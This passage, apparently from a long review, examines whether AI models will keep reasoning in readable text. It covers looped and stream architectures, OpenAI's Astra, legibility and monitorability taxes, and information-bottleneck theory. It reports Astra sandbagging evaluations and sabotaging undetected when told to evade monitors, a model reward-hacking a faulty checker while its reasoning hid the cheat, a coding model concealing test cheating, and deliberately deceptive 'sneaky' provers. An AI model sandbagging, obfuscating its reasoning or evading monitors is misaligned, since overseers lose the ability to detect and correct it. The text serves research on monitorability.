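The company tested four streams on mixture-of-experts models with 80 billion and 617 billion parameters, far larger than any of the looped models above. It started from trained models and added the streams for about the last trillion tokens of training. Before instruction tuning, average benchmark scores rose by 0.99 points in the smaller model and 1.03 in the larger. After brief tuning, both models beat their ordinary counterparts on all nine benchmarks, by 0.2 to 4.2 points.

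Training on each batch took 5.1 times as long with streams in the 80-billion-parameter model and 4.4 times as long in the other. Because the streams were added late in training, they increased total training time by only about 22% and 18%, assuming that all ordinary batches take equally long. WeChat AI does not report how much the ordinary models would have improved with the same extra training time. It did find that streams raised the 617-billion-parameter model's score on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems, by half a point, while better post-training raised the ordinary version's score from 24% to 60%.

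WeChat AI prefers streams to loops partly because streams run in parallel, while each loop has to wait for the one before it. When a server handles only a few requests at once, its chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, and the extra streams can use that idle capacity. Loops also fit poorly with pipeline parallelism, a common way of training models too large for one group of chips. Each group holds a few layers and passes its results to the next group. A loop sends work back to groups that already have the next batch to process.

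Streams, like the filler tokens that helped Astra with competition mathematics, do not let a model take more steps in sequence. By Sheffield and colleagues' formula, four streams would raise the opaque serial depth of a 60-layer model only from 4,920 to 5,040, whereas running all its layers twice would double that depth.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's Astra uses recurrent depth. According to Hashim, its source was an unnamed person with knowledge of the model's development. OpenAI has not published the architecture, and its chief scientist, Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. If Kahn's summary is accurate, they came close to confirming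 that Astra uses recurrent depth.

To explain Pachocki's claim that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a four-layer model that runs layers 2 and 3 three times. A token goes through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so the depth is eight. For someone trying to read the model's reasoning, this is no worse than an ordinary eight-layer model, and developers had been adding layers for years without protest. By comparison, Geiping and colleagues' model is more than 16 times as deep with 32 loops as it would be without repetition.

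Alexander also asks why OpenAI would stop at a few loops. One reason is that a model that runs its layers ten times per token can generate only about a tenth as many tokens with the same compute, and at some point a longer chain of thought helps more than extra loops. In *SMELT*, two loops did better than three or four, which suggests that this point may come after only a few loops. A second reason is that models learn to reason in words from human text, but have no such examples of long reasoning in hidden states.

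OpenAI has been more open about the effect on monitoring. Its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in innocent-looking text, which suggests to the company that the risk may mostly concern tasks that need little reasoning. According to Astra's system card, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026), merely telling Astra about a monitor can make it shorten its chain of thought disproportionately.

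Whether looping caused any of this is in dispute. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher and the first author of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, attributes the decline to more intelligent models, not to changes in architecture. Pachocki also expects monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. This explanation is plausible because models were already getting better at answering without written steps before Astra.

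There is some evidence on the other side. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested OpenAI's models on chains of simple arithmetic steps with no written reasoning. The chain length at which Astra succeeded half the time was about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol and seven times that of GPT-4. The author finds this surprising if Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, but says that it proves nothing by itself. Depth only sets an upper limit, and a better-trained model may use more of its layers.

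Cache sharing could also make the layer count misleading. Normally each loop stores its own keys and values, and a later token's first loop reads what earlier tokens stored in their first loop. If all loops share one cache to save memory, as they can in Geiping and colleagues' model, a later token's first loop might read what an earlier token computed in its last loop. Hidden computation could then continue from token to token with no fixed limit. This could happen only when the model processes tokens one at a time, as it does when writing but usually not when reading a prompt. OpenAI has not said whether Astra shares one cache across loops.

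Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that a company could help settle such questions by publishing the opaque serial depth of its leading models and having an outside evaluator check the figures. The company would also report how much a new architecture raises scores without written reasoning compared with scores overall. If scores without written reasoning rise much more than they have in the past for the same overall progress, the architecture is a likely cause.

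Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much looping adds to Astra's abilities, because the company has not published a comparison with a version without looping. Kahn writes that looped transformers can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, but does not name the studies. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the comparisons at equal compute. *SMELT*'s saving of 7% to 18% seems a more realistic estimate, though OpenAI may have found a better design.

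### Arguments for leaving text

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes hypothetical AI systems that reason in neuralese, feeding each top-layer hidden state directly back into the bottom layer. It argues that a company would gain a large advantage by removing the token bottleneck, because a token carries only about as many bits as one of the thousands of numbers in a hidden state.

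The comparison is correct, but the gains from feeding hidden states back into the model have so far been tiny compared with a ratio of thousands. One reason may be that much of the information in the hidden state is useless for the next step. A model choosing between "68" and "86" has to pass on its choice, but it may not need to pass on every detail of its uncertainty.

Another argument is that a model able to reason in both text and hidden states should in principle never do worse than a text-only model, because it can write whenever writing works better. Training can also adjust hidden states directly, which it cannot do with sampled tokens. But both points concern what a model could learn, and the poor results of many latent methods show that training can fall far short of that.

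The balance may shift as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. In that stage a model already generates its answers one token at a time, so passing hidden states along adds little time. Recurrence mainly slows pretraining, and until 2025 developers spent roughly 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on all later training. xAI's announcement of Grok 4 that year seemed to imply that the two amounts had become about equal.

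How people think is weak evidence for either side. Some people report that they have no inner voice and still reason well, which suggests that words are not essential. Others cannot solve a hard problem without talking to themselves or taking notes.

### Arguments for staying with text

The main technical obstacle to *AI 2027*'s version of neuralese is that feedback from token to token rules out ordinary parallel training, so developers have to approximate the feedback with repeated passes. Looping avoids this problem because the model still processes all positions together within each loop, even though the loops run one after another. This probably makes looping easier to adopt than token-to-token feedback.

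Loops still add time to each training step. A training run rarely lasts more than about six months, because by then better chips and methods are available. If the extra depth doubles the time per step, the run fits half as many steps. Larger batches can make up for some of the lost steps, but beyond a certain size, increasing them further helps little.

Models can also learn to reason in text from the enormous amount of written reasoning on the internet, and nothing comparable exists in vectors. Whatever a model thinks in, it still has to produce essays, emails and programs. It loses little by writing its reasoning down if its internal concepts resemble human ones, but has to translate if they don't. Even a somewhat more efficient way of reasoning may not justify retraining a model to use it.

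Researchers have known since the 1990s that recurrent networks are hard to train, and transformers replaced them partly for that reason. The long record of failed attempts used to be a separate argument against recurrence, but it is weaker now that *SMELT* and WeChat AI have reported gains in models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Those models still reason in text and only do more computation between tokens, so they don't show that a model can do without reasoning in text.

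Readable reasoning is also useful commercially. Developers read it to find out why a model fails and to build filters against misuse, and customers can use it to improve their prompts. Kahn mentions an opposing incentive, that competitors find it harder to copy a model whose reasoning they cannot see. But a company can get the same protection by hiding the text from users while its own staff still read it, as OpenAI already does with most of its models' reasoning.

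Safety is the reason most likely to conflict with a company's other interests. Several experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. Kokotajlo told Pachocki that even if OpenAI goes no further, others might, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also discussed recurrent depth, according to Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's account of the original report.

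## What it costs to keep the text readable

A model that reasons only in text can still become hard to follow, because a transformer works the same way whether or not the words it writes make sense to a person. Keeping the reasoning readable may lower accuracy or require more computation, even if developers don't change the architecture. How much they lose depends on what they mean by readable. Some researchers ask only that the text stay in one language. Others want a person to be able to check it, or a monitor to be able to predict from it what the model will do.

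### Rewarding only the answer

Pretraining rewards a model for writing as people do, but reinforcement learning for reasoning usually does not. The model writes a solution, a program checks the final answer, and the reward does not depend on how the model reached it.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes a model called R1-Zero that learned to reason this way. DeepSeek started from a pretrained model and skipped the usual training on worked examples, because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. For each question the model wrote 16 solutions. Each one could earn a reward for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. The algorithm then compared each solution with the others for the same question:

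advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are correct and each of those earns one point. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one has −0.58. Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, so training makes all the tokens of a correct solution more likely and all those of a wrong one less likely. If a correct solution switched into Chinese halfway through, training makes that switch more likely too, whether or not it helped.

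Over thousands of questions, such accidents should partly cancel out, because they also turn up in wrong solutions. But little reverses a shift in wording once it has happened. DeepSeek penalized the model slightly for moving away from a reference copy, but it replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty could only slow a drift. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

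Rewarding a model's outputs can also change its reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways this can happen when developers train a model to produce safe-looking outputs. The model may learn a general habit of looking safe, which carries over into its reasoning. Training may also reinforce harmless-looking reasoning because it makes a harmless-looking output more likely. The paper's two countermeasures improved both monitorability and task performance compared with ordinary training.

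Reinforcement learning does not always make reasoning harder to follow. OpenAI tracked monitorability during two of its large training runs and found that it rose at first and then changed little, though the company warns that two runs cannot rule out a decline with much more training. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also finds that training on checkable answers can raise monitorability, and links the gain to the model's reasoning becoming narrower and more predictable. Training on very hard tasks brought almost no gain, and allowing longer contexts during training could reduce the gain even when it improved performance.

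### A reward for staying in one language

For R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. It then added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

DeepSeek adds this fraction directly to the rest of the reward. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a correct solution entirely in English scores 2, and one with 30% of its words in Chinese scores 1.7. A wrong solution entirely in English scores 1, the same as a correct one entirely in Chinese.

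According to *DeepSeek-R1*, rewarding the model for keeping its reasoning in one language slightly lowered its performance. Math scores stayed about level and coding scores fell a little. DeepSeek kept the reward anyway because people prefer reasoning they can read.

The loss might mean that mixing languages helped the model reason, or it might come from adding a second goal of any kind. A second goal changes which solutions training favours, so some of the training signal no longer concerns correct answers. Training with an equally strong reward for something irrelevant, such as short sentences, would show how much of the loss comes from having a second goal. The language reward also covers very little of what makes a text readable, since English words in no sensible order would earn it in full.

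### Passages that make no sense

*open weight training practices and implications for cot*, a forum review of how developers train open models, notes that GPT-5's chains of thought have included gibberish, although it finds that current models mostly reason in a way people can understand. Removing such passages would lower accuracy if they carry part of the reasoning, but not if they are leftovers from training.

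If accuracy falls when the odd passages are deleted and the model has to answer from the readable remainder, the cause is hard to identify. The passages may have held intermediate results in a private code, but deleting them also removes positions at which the model could compute, and counting from 1 to 500 was enough to improve Astra's mathematics. The remaining text is also unlike anything the model produces itself, because it refers to missing steps. Simply comparing answers that contain gibberish with answers that don't would make gibberish look harmful if it appears mostly on hard problems.

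A better control would replace each odd passage with one of the same length from a different problem. If accuracy stayed the same, the original passage probably contained no information specific to its problem.

Perfectly readable text can fail a similar test. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) cut chains of thought off at successive points and sampled continuations from each. They called a passage consequential if adding it clearly changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, only 42% of the chains written by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, contained a consequential passage. Some of the remaining text may have had no effect on the answer. In other cases, several passages may have had the same effect, so that none of them changed the probability much on its own.

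### Reasoning in the user's language

A chain of thought in English, however clear, is useless to someone who reads only Thai. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how making a model reason in the user's language affects its performance. They collected 370 mathematics and science questions, each in 11 languages, and tested six open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini translated the harder questions, so poor translations may explain some of the models' difficulty in languages other than English.

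Just asking the model to reason in a particular language often failed, so Qi and colleagues also started its reasoning with a sentence in that language saying it would think in that language. Each cell in this table gives the figure for the plain request, then the figure for the forced opening, both averaged over all 11 languages.

| Model | AIME: reasoned in the requested language | AIME accuracy | GPQA accuracy | School mathematics accuracy |
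|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled, 1.5 billion | 49% → 87% | 4.8% → 2.7% | 10.5% → 6.9% | 28.6% → 21.8% |
| R1-distilled, 7 billion | 49% → 91% | 17.4% → 8.3% | 25.5% → 19.2% | 50.5% → 48.9% |
| R1-distilled, 14 billion | 41% → 96% | 27.2% → 14.4% | 40.5% → 29.1% | 68.1% → 63.9% |
| R1-distilled, 32 billion | 46% → 98% | 25.5% → 17.0% | 40.3% → 33.4% | 70.2% → 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 28% → 84% | 31.2% → 17.2% | 26.6% → 23.4% | 57.3% → 51.7% |
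| Skywork-OR1, 32 billion | 33% → 96% | 44.8% → 29.6% | 53.6% → 39.8% | 75.4% → 71.9% |

Every model lost accuracy on the two harder tests. Qi and colleagues say that larger models lose less, but their figures only partly support this. The largest R1-distilled model lost a third of its accuracy on AIME, while the smaller ones lost 44% to 52%. But the larger Skywork model lost 14 points on GPQA, compared with 3 for the smaller one.

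The averages combine languages with very different results. When simply asked to think in the language of the question, the 32-billion-parameter R1-distilled model did so almost every time on Russian AIME questions and 96% of the time on German ones. On French questions it thought in English 97% of the time, and on Japanese questions it thought in Chinese 80% of the time. Reasoning in English consistently gave higher accuracy, whatever the language of the question.

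*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports the same model's accuracy on logic puzzles written in different languages, so the figures also reflect any trouble the model had understanding the puzzles.

| Language of the puzzle | Two characters | Eight characters |
|---|---|---|
| English | 95% | 70% |
| French | 81% | 60% |
| Japanese | 59% | 19% |
| Arabic | 45% | 25% |

More training reduces the mismatch between the language requested and the language the model reasons in. Qi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled model on 100 or 250 worked solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. Even 100 examples made it better at reasoning in the right language, but accuracy still suffered. Models trained in those languages from the start might have done better.

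These losses come from making the text readable to a particular person. A safety team that reads English can avoid them by letting the model think in English. For other users, a separate system could translate the reasoning afterwards, but those users would have to trust the translation.

### Familiar words as the easiest medium

Pretraining helps explain why English works so well. A pretrained model already knows how to write and use English reasoning, but it would have to learn an invented code from scratch, as it does with vectors. Reinforcement learning also strengthens solutions that the model already produces occasionally, and a pretrained model will rarely produce a useful private language by chance.

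*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) tests how well a model uses existing reasoning, separately from how well it writes its own. The model usually answered more accurately when given Swahili or Telugu reasoning translated into English than when given the original. Since the translation was meant to preserve the meaning, the model seems to be better at using English reasoning as well as at writing it. The paper suggests this may be because English makes up a large share of pretraining and instruction data.

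Reinforcement learning can strengthen this preference. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) used the same kind of training as R1-Zero in several languages and found that the chain of thought gradually reverted to the language most common in pretraining. Performance in less common languages fell sharply. R1-Zero fits this pattern, since it mixed English and Chinese, the two main languages in its base model's training data.

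Training for accuracy may therefore favour text that an overseer who knows those languages can read, at least up to a point. The models in both studies got their habits mostly from pretraining. A much longer run of reinforcement learning would give a model more chances to develop its own shortcuts.

### The legibility tax

Reasoning can be in good English and still be hard to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) calls reasoning legible if it is clear and easy to check, and proposes a way to train for it. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. Training rewards a larger model, the prover, for solutions that the verifier accepts. These must be correct when the prover is in its "helpful" role and wrong when it is in its "sneaky" role.

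The models train in rounds. If the sneaky prover learns to get wrong answers accepted by wording them confidently, the verifier trains on those fakes and learns to ignore the wording. The helpful prover then has to get its answers accepted some other way, such as by showing each step of a calculation, which is harder to fake when the answer is wrong.

During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although they played no part in the training. But they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the method also produces a model that is good at deceiving people.

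The helpful prover solved about 60% of a set of school mathematics problems, while a model trained only to be correct solved about 80%. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) argues that much of the legibility tax comes from asking one model both to find the answer and to make it checkable. The paper defines a prover as checkable if some verifier accepts all its correct solutions and rejects all wrong ones. A checkable prover can therefore still get problems wrong. Since finding the answer and making it checkable are separate tasks, Kim and Lee gave them to separate models.

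They first trained a solver, based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, solely for correct answers. They then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work so that a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier would accept it, while keeping the solver's answer. A sneaky translator argued for wrong answers, as in the original game. On 1,024 test problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions scored 56.9%. A single prover trained in a similar way to Kirchner and colleagues' scored 22.3%.

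The 35-point tax in this comparison is much larger than the original 20 points, so the single prover may have been a weak baseline. Kim and Lee offer another explanation, which is that their single prover had to write its proof without reasoning first. If that is the main reason, giving the prover a private scratchpad might remove much of the tax without a second model.

The researchers report that translation made the text shorter and more structured, but they did not test whether people found it easier to check. A user also has to pay for two texts per answer instead of one. More importantly for safety, they call a translation faithful if it ends with the solver's answer, as theirs did 99.8% of the time, even though it may reach that answer through entirely different reasoning. The translation can help someone check a sum, but it doesn't show why the solver did what it did.

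### The monitorability tax

In its study of monitorability, OpenAI looked at what a developer would give up to get reasoning that reveals more about the model's behaviour. It trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100 and gave them all the same reinforcement learning data. It then ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared models that reached the same average score on science, mathematics and programming tests.

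The monitors had to infer facts about the model's behaviour in 24 test environments. In some of them, the researchers changed the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor had to find evidence in the reasoning that this had changed the answer. OpenAI scores monitors by g-mean², normally the share of positive cases they catch multiplied by the share of negative cases they clear. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest answers would score 0.72, while one that flags everything would score zero.

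A smaller model that reasons at length can often match a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor, probably because more of its thinking has to appear in the text. OpenAI calls the downside of using the smaller model instead the "monitorability tax".

OpenAI uses the term "tax" for both the extra compute needed to reach the same ability and the ability lost at the same compute. In an invented example, a large model uses 4 units of compute per token and scores 70% after writing 1,000 tokens, for a total of 4,000 units. A small model uses 1 unit per token and needs 6,000 tokens to reach 70%, for a total of 6,000 units. At equal ability, the tax is 2,000 units, or 50% more compute. With 6,000 units, the large model could have written 1,500 tokens and might have scored 72%, so the tax at equal compute is 2 percentage points. OpenAI describes this second tax as small compared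 with the gain in monitorability.

OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was clearly out of line with the others in monitorability, so chance may have affected the comparison. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, and a small model might do worse on unfamiliar work. OpenAI did not count the extra time users may have to wait. A developer can switch to a smaller model only if it reaches the required score, which may not be possible for the hardest tasks.

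Follow-up questions add overhead only when there is a reason to look. After the model has answered, a monitor can ask whether the model used the hint in a meaningful way, then read the reasoning the model writes before replying. This improved monitorability, especially when the model's original reasoning was brief. Showing the monitor only the reply helped less, so the reasoning evidently contained more useful information than the reply.

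### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

The two Anwar papers try to make the reasoning itself more informative. The earlier one, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, describes a model trained on mathematics with a faulty checker that accepted any negative number, while a monitor looked for cheating in the model's reasoning. When asked what fraction of a snowball remained, the model wrote plausible working that ended in one half, then answered −50. The monitor detected no cheating in the reasoning, and the model received its reward.

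The working in that example tells a reader almost nothing about the answer. Anwar and colleagues therefore reward a quantity called mutual information, which measures how much knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. For each question, the model writes n chains of thought with an output for each. For output o and its own chain z, the reward is:

r = (1 / length of o) × [ln p(o | z) − ln(average of p(o | z′) over all n chains z′)]

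Suppose there are four chains and the output is one token long. The model gives that output a probability of 0.8 after the chain that produced it and 0.2 after each of the other three. The average is 0.35, so the reward is ln(0.8 / 0.35), or about 0.83. If all four chains made the output equally likely, the reward would be zero. The snowball model could have answered −50 after almost any reasoning, so its reward would have been very small.

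This reward needs no examples of misbehaviour and no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool. But a model could still score well by using harmless words as a private code for its answer, and a human reader would learn nothing from them. The earlier paper proves that some mutual information is necessary but not sufficient for reasoning to help a monitor.

Anwar and colleagues try to close the loophole by limiting how much training can change the probabilities of outputs that follow a given chain. If "so I will hard-code the test answers" led to cheating in the original model, this limit discourages training from giving the sentence a different meaning. They also cap the reward for chains that are already informative, so that training concentrates on the least informative ones.

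One experiment started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide it. It passed the visible tests but failed held-out ones 86% of the time, and a monitor reading its reasoning caught only 1.4% of these cases. After the new training, the model cheated 27% of the time and the monitor caught 37% of the cheating, with few false alarms. Correct solutions rose from 11% to 49%. Without the limit on outputs, the monitor caught more cheating, but false alarms rose to 20% and only 21% of solutions were correct.

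A further test traced the improvement to the retrained model's reasoning. When the original cheating model continued from that reasoning, it solved 48% of the tasks, compared with 12% when it used its own. It could already write correct programs, given the right reasoning. The large gain in performance is therefore weak evidence about models that do not start out cheating.

The better evidence on any loss of capability in an ordinary model comes from GPT-OSS-120B. Anwar and colleagues trained both the original model and a version previously trained with a length penalty to reason briefly. The table gives accuracy before and after training under the looser of two limits on how far outputs could change.

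| Model | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.4% | 78.6% | 77.9% |
| Original, after training for informative reasoning | 49.6% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| Shortened | 44.3% | 75.5% | 58.8% |
| Shortened, after training for informative reasoning | 46.6% | 76.7% | 64.2% |

The original model shows no clear loss. The GPQA and AIME sets have only 198 and 60 questions, so differences of 1 to 3 points could easily be chance. MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, has 6,191 questions here, so its result makes a loss of more than about a point unlikely.

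It is less clear how much more readable the large model became. A language model judged whether each chain included all the reasoning the answer needed and whether a person could follow it. On GPQA, Anwar and colleagues report that their training recovered 56% of what the shortened model had lost on this measure, while keeping 80% of the saving in tokens. But an appendix table gives the recovered model 3.465 out of 4, slightly below the 3.480 they report for the shortened model before recovery, so the two scores cannot be directly comparable. The gains are clearer in smaller models tested on harmful requests. On one such benchmark, a monitor's accuracy at predicting whether the response would be safe, averaged over safe and unsafe cases, rose from 64% to 75%.

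The original model also wrote longer chains after training. Their average length on GPQA rose from 71 sentences to 115 with the looser limit and to 81 with the tighter one. The longer reasoning may have helped keep accuracy up. If so, keeping the text readable mainly takes extra compute, as with OpenAI's smaller models.

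## Why a narrow channel might improve learning

Reasoning in text may reduce a model's accuracy or require more compute, but it could also help the model learn. A model trained on a limited number of examples can pick up patterns that hold in those examples only by accident. Suppose every training problem about eggs happens to have an odd answer. A model that passes all its information from one step to the next could learn to favor odd answers whenever the word "eggs" appears. If it first has to reduce the problem to "3 × 12 − 5", the word is no longer available when it works out the answer. A narrow channel leaves room for fewer accidental patterns, so what the model learns is more likely to hold for new problems.

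Researchers give two other reasons for restricting a channel to a few symbols. Rounding to the nearest symbol removes small errors, and describing a problem in a few symbols may push a model to break it into reusable parts. Neither is regularisation in the strict sense, and each could be true without the other.

### Keeping only what predicts the answer

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) described the idea of a useful narrow channel mathematically in *The information bottleneck method*. One of their examples is speech. A transcript contains far less information than a recording, but it keeps all the words. Whether it is a good summary depends on what someone wants to predict from it. For example, it doesn't help anyone recognise the speaker's voice.

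Call the input X, the answer Y and the message Z. The best message is the one that minimises

I(X; Z) − β · I(Z; Y)

Here I is mutual information, so I(X; Z) measures how much the message reveals about the input, and I(Z; Y) measures how much it reveals about the answer. β sets the weight given to each bit of information about the answer.

Suppose the input is a whole number from 1 to 16, all equally likely, and the answer is whether it is even. Sending the number itself takes 4 bits and gives 1 bit about the answer, so with β = 2 the formula comes to 4 − 2 = 2. Sending nothing gives 0, and sending only "even" or "odd" gives 1 − 2 = −1, which is the best of the three because lower is better. If β were below 1, sending nothing would be best.

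A message computed from the input can't contain more information about the answer than the input does. Compression therefore can't improve the predictions of someone who already knows exactly how inputs and answers are related. Tishby and colleagues assume this relation is known and don't address how to learn it from a sample. If compression helps learning, it must be because data is limited.

Tishby and other colleagues later used the information bottleneck to explain why deep learning works. According to *Neural spikes as rare events* (2023), Saxe and colleagues disputed this in 2019, arguing that the supporting results depended on a particular experimental setup. The dispute is about explaining ordinary networks, so it does not settle whether a deliberately narrow channel would help.

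### Counting the rules a receiver could learn

A simple model with two parts shows how a narrow channel can limit overfitting. A sender turns each problem into one of M possible messages, and a receiver sees only the message and answers yes or no. For now, the sender is fixed and only the receiver learns. The receiver chooses an answer for each message, so there are 2^M rules it could learn, or eight if there are three messages.

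For a single rule chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading the training data can be. The probability that the rule's true error rate exceeds its error rate on n random examples by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). The receiver picks its rule after seeing the data, so the bound has to cover all 2^M rules at once. Multiplying the probability by 2^M and setting the result equal to δ, the accepted risk of being wrong, gives

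ε = √((M · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), ε is about 0.027 for 16 messages, so whichever rule the receiver learns, its error rate on new problems is at most 2.7 percentage points higher than in training. For 1,024 messages, ε is about 0.19. For 65,536 messages, ε is above 1, and the bound guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1.

A narrow channel can also raise the error in training. If a question has four equally likely answers and the message can take only two values, the receiver can be right at most half the time, no matter how much data it has. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in self-supervised learning, describes the same trade-off between compressing the input and preserving what is relevant.

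Suppose a narrow channel with 16 possible messages allows a training error of 12%, and a wide one with 1,024 allows 2%. With 10,000 examples, the guaranteed maximum error is 14.7% for the narrow channel and 20.9% for the wide one. With a million examples, it is 12.3% and 3.9%. More data makes the narrow channel's protection against overfitting less valuable, but doesn't restore the information lost in the channel.

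The right width may differ from problem to problem. In *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization*, Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2022) let a network choose among channels of different sizes for each input. They prove a better guarantee than for a single fixed size when the average channel is sufficiently narrower and the training error is no higher. But offering more sizes also weakens this guarantee, which limits how many are useful. A chain of thought adapts similarly when a model writes more for harder problems.

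### Why the bound does not cover a chain of thought

Written reasoning has far too many possible messages for this bound. One token from a vocabulary of 200,000 allows 200,000 messages, so keeping ε at 0.1 would take about 7 million examples. Two tokens would take about 1.4 trillion. A chain of 1,000 tokens has about 10⁵³⁰¹ possible messages. Grammar and meaning rule out nearly all of them, but even one bit of choice per token would leave about 10³⁰¹.

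*Reasoning about Reasoning* explains that a long enough chain can make up for how little information each token carries. But a longer chain also allows more possible messages. A model that writes thousands of tokens may lose little of the information it needs, but then the small size of each step does not protect it under this bound.

Long chains can still generalise well when the bound fails, because the bound covers every rule a receiver could learn, including absurd ones that training would never find. Models that reason at length evidently do solve new problems, so an explanation of how they generalise must involve what training favours as well as the number of possible messages.

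*Discrete-Valued Neural Communication* (Liu, Lamb and colleagues, 2021) derives a bound that looks much more favourable. The paper's method splits a vector into G segments and replaces each with the nearest vector in a codebook of L learned vectors. Its bound has G · ln L where the one above has M · ln 2. The paper's example, a sentence such as "John owns a car", has G = 15 and L = 30. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.05, compared with more than 7 for a continuous vector of 100,000 numbers.

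But their bound applies to each possible message separately, limiting how much that message's contribution to the average error can differ between training data and new data. With 15 segments and 30 codebook entries, there are about 10²² messages, so tiny differences could add up to a large error. The result shows that discrete messages have a smaller bound than continuous ones, but it gives no useful guarantee about the whole model.

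### When the sender learns too

In a language model, the sender learns from the same data as the receiver, and a narrow channel doesn't prevent the sender from overfitting. A sender could memorise the answers to all 10,000 training questions and pass each one as a single bit. It would make no errors in training but would have to guess on new questions.

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, prove bounds for both cases. With a fixed sender, the gap between error on new data and error in training is at most

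a · √((I(X; Z | Y) · ln 2 + b) / n) + c / √n

I(X; Z | Y) is the information the message contains about the input beyond what the answer reveals. In the even-or-odd example, it is 3 bits if the sender passes on the whole number and zero if it sends only "even" or "odd". When the sender learns too, the bound adds, inside the square root, the information that the sender's learned weights contain about the training set. The memorising sender passes on little about each input, but its weights would contain a lot about the training set.

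The proof assumes that the error measure has an upper limit, that every example comes independently from the same source, and that there are finitely many possible inputs and senders. The last assumption holds on a digital computer, and Kawaguchi and colleagues show how to relax it.

For a fixed sender, a, b and c grow at most logarithmically with the number of examples, but they can be large. Suppose there are a million possible inputs, each with an answer fixed by a coin toss, and the sender passes on the whole input. A receiver that memorises 10,000 answers makes no training errors but has to guess on nearly all inputs, so the gap is about 0.5. Without a, b and c, the square root would be under 0.04. The result therefore describes how the gap shrinks as data grows, and a small value of I(X; Z | Y) doesn't always mean a small gap.

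They also checked whether these quantities track the gap in practice, using 540 image classifiers with different designs and training settings. The information in the messages and weights combined had a correlation of 0.85 with the gap, compared with 0.71 for the messages alone and 0.29 for the weights alone. But when they compared only the ranking of the models, the information in the messages, averaged over all layers, did almost as well as the combination (0.85 versus 0.86). These correlations suggest that compression matters, but the researchers did not force any of the classifiers to use a narrower channel, so the experiment can't show that doing so would improve a classifier.

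Kawaguchi and colleagues stress that controlling the bottleneck is "not the only or necessary way" to control the error on new data. More training data can also control it, as can other constraints such as weight decay, which keeps a model's weights small. With these, a model with a wide channel could generalise just as well.

### Rounding away small errors

Digital transmission shows how discrete symbols can keep errors from building up. Suppose a cable carries either 0 or 5 volts, and each stretch adds about 0.3 volts of random noise. A repeater at the end of each stretch rounds the voltage to 0 or 5, whichever is closer, before sending it on, so the noise doesn't carry over. Without rounding, the noise from 100 stretches would add up to about 3 volts, enough for a 0 to be read as a 5.

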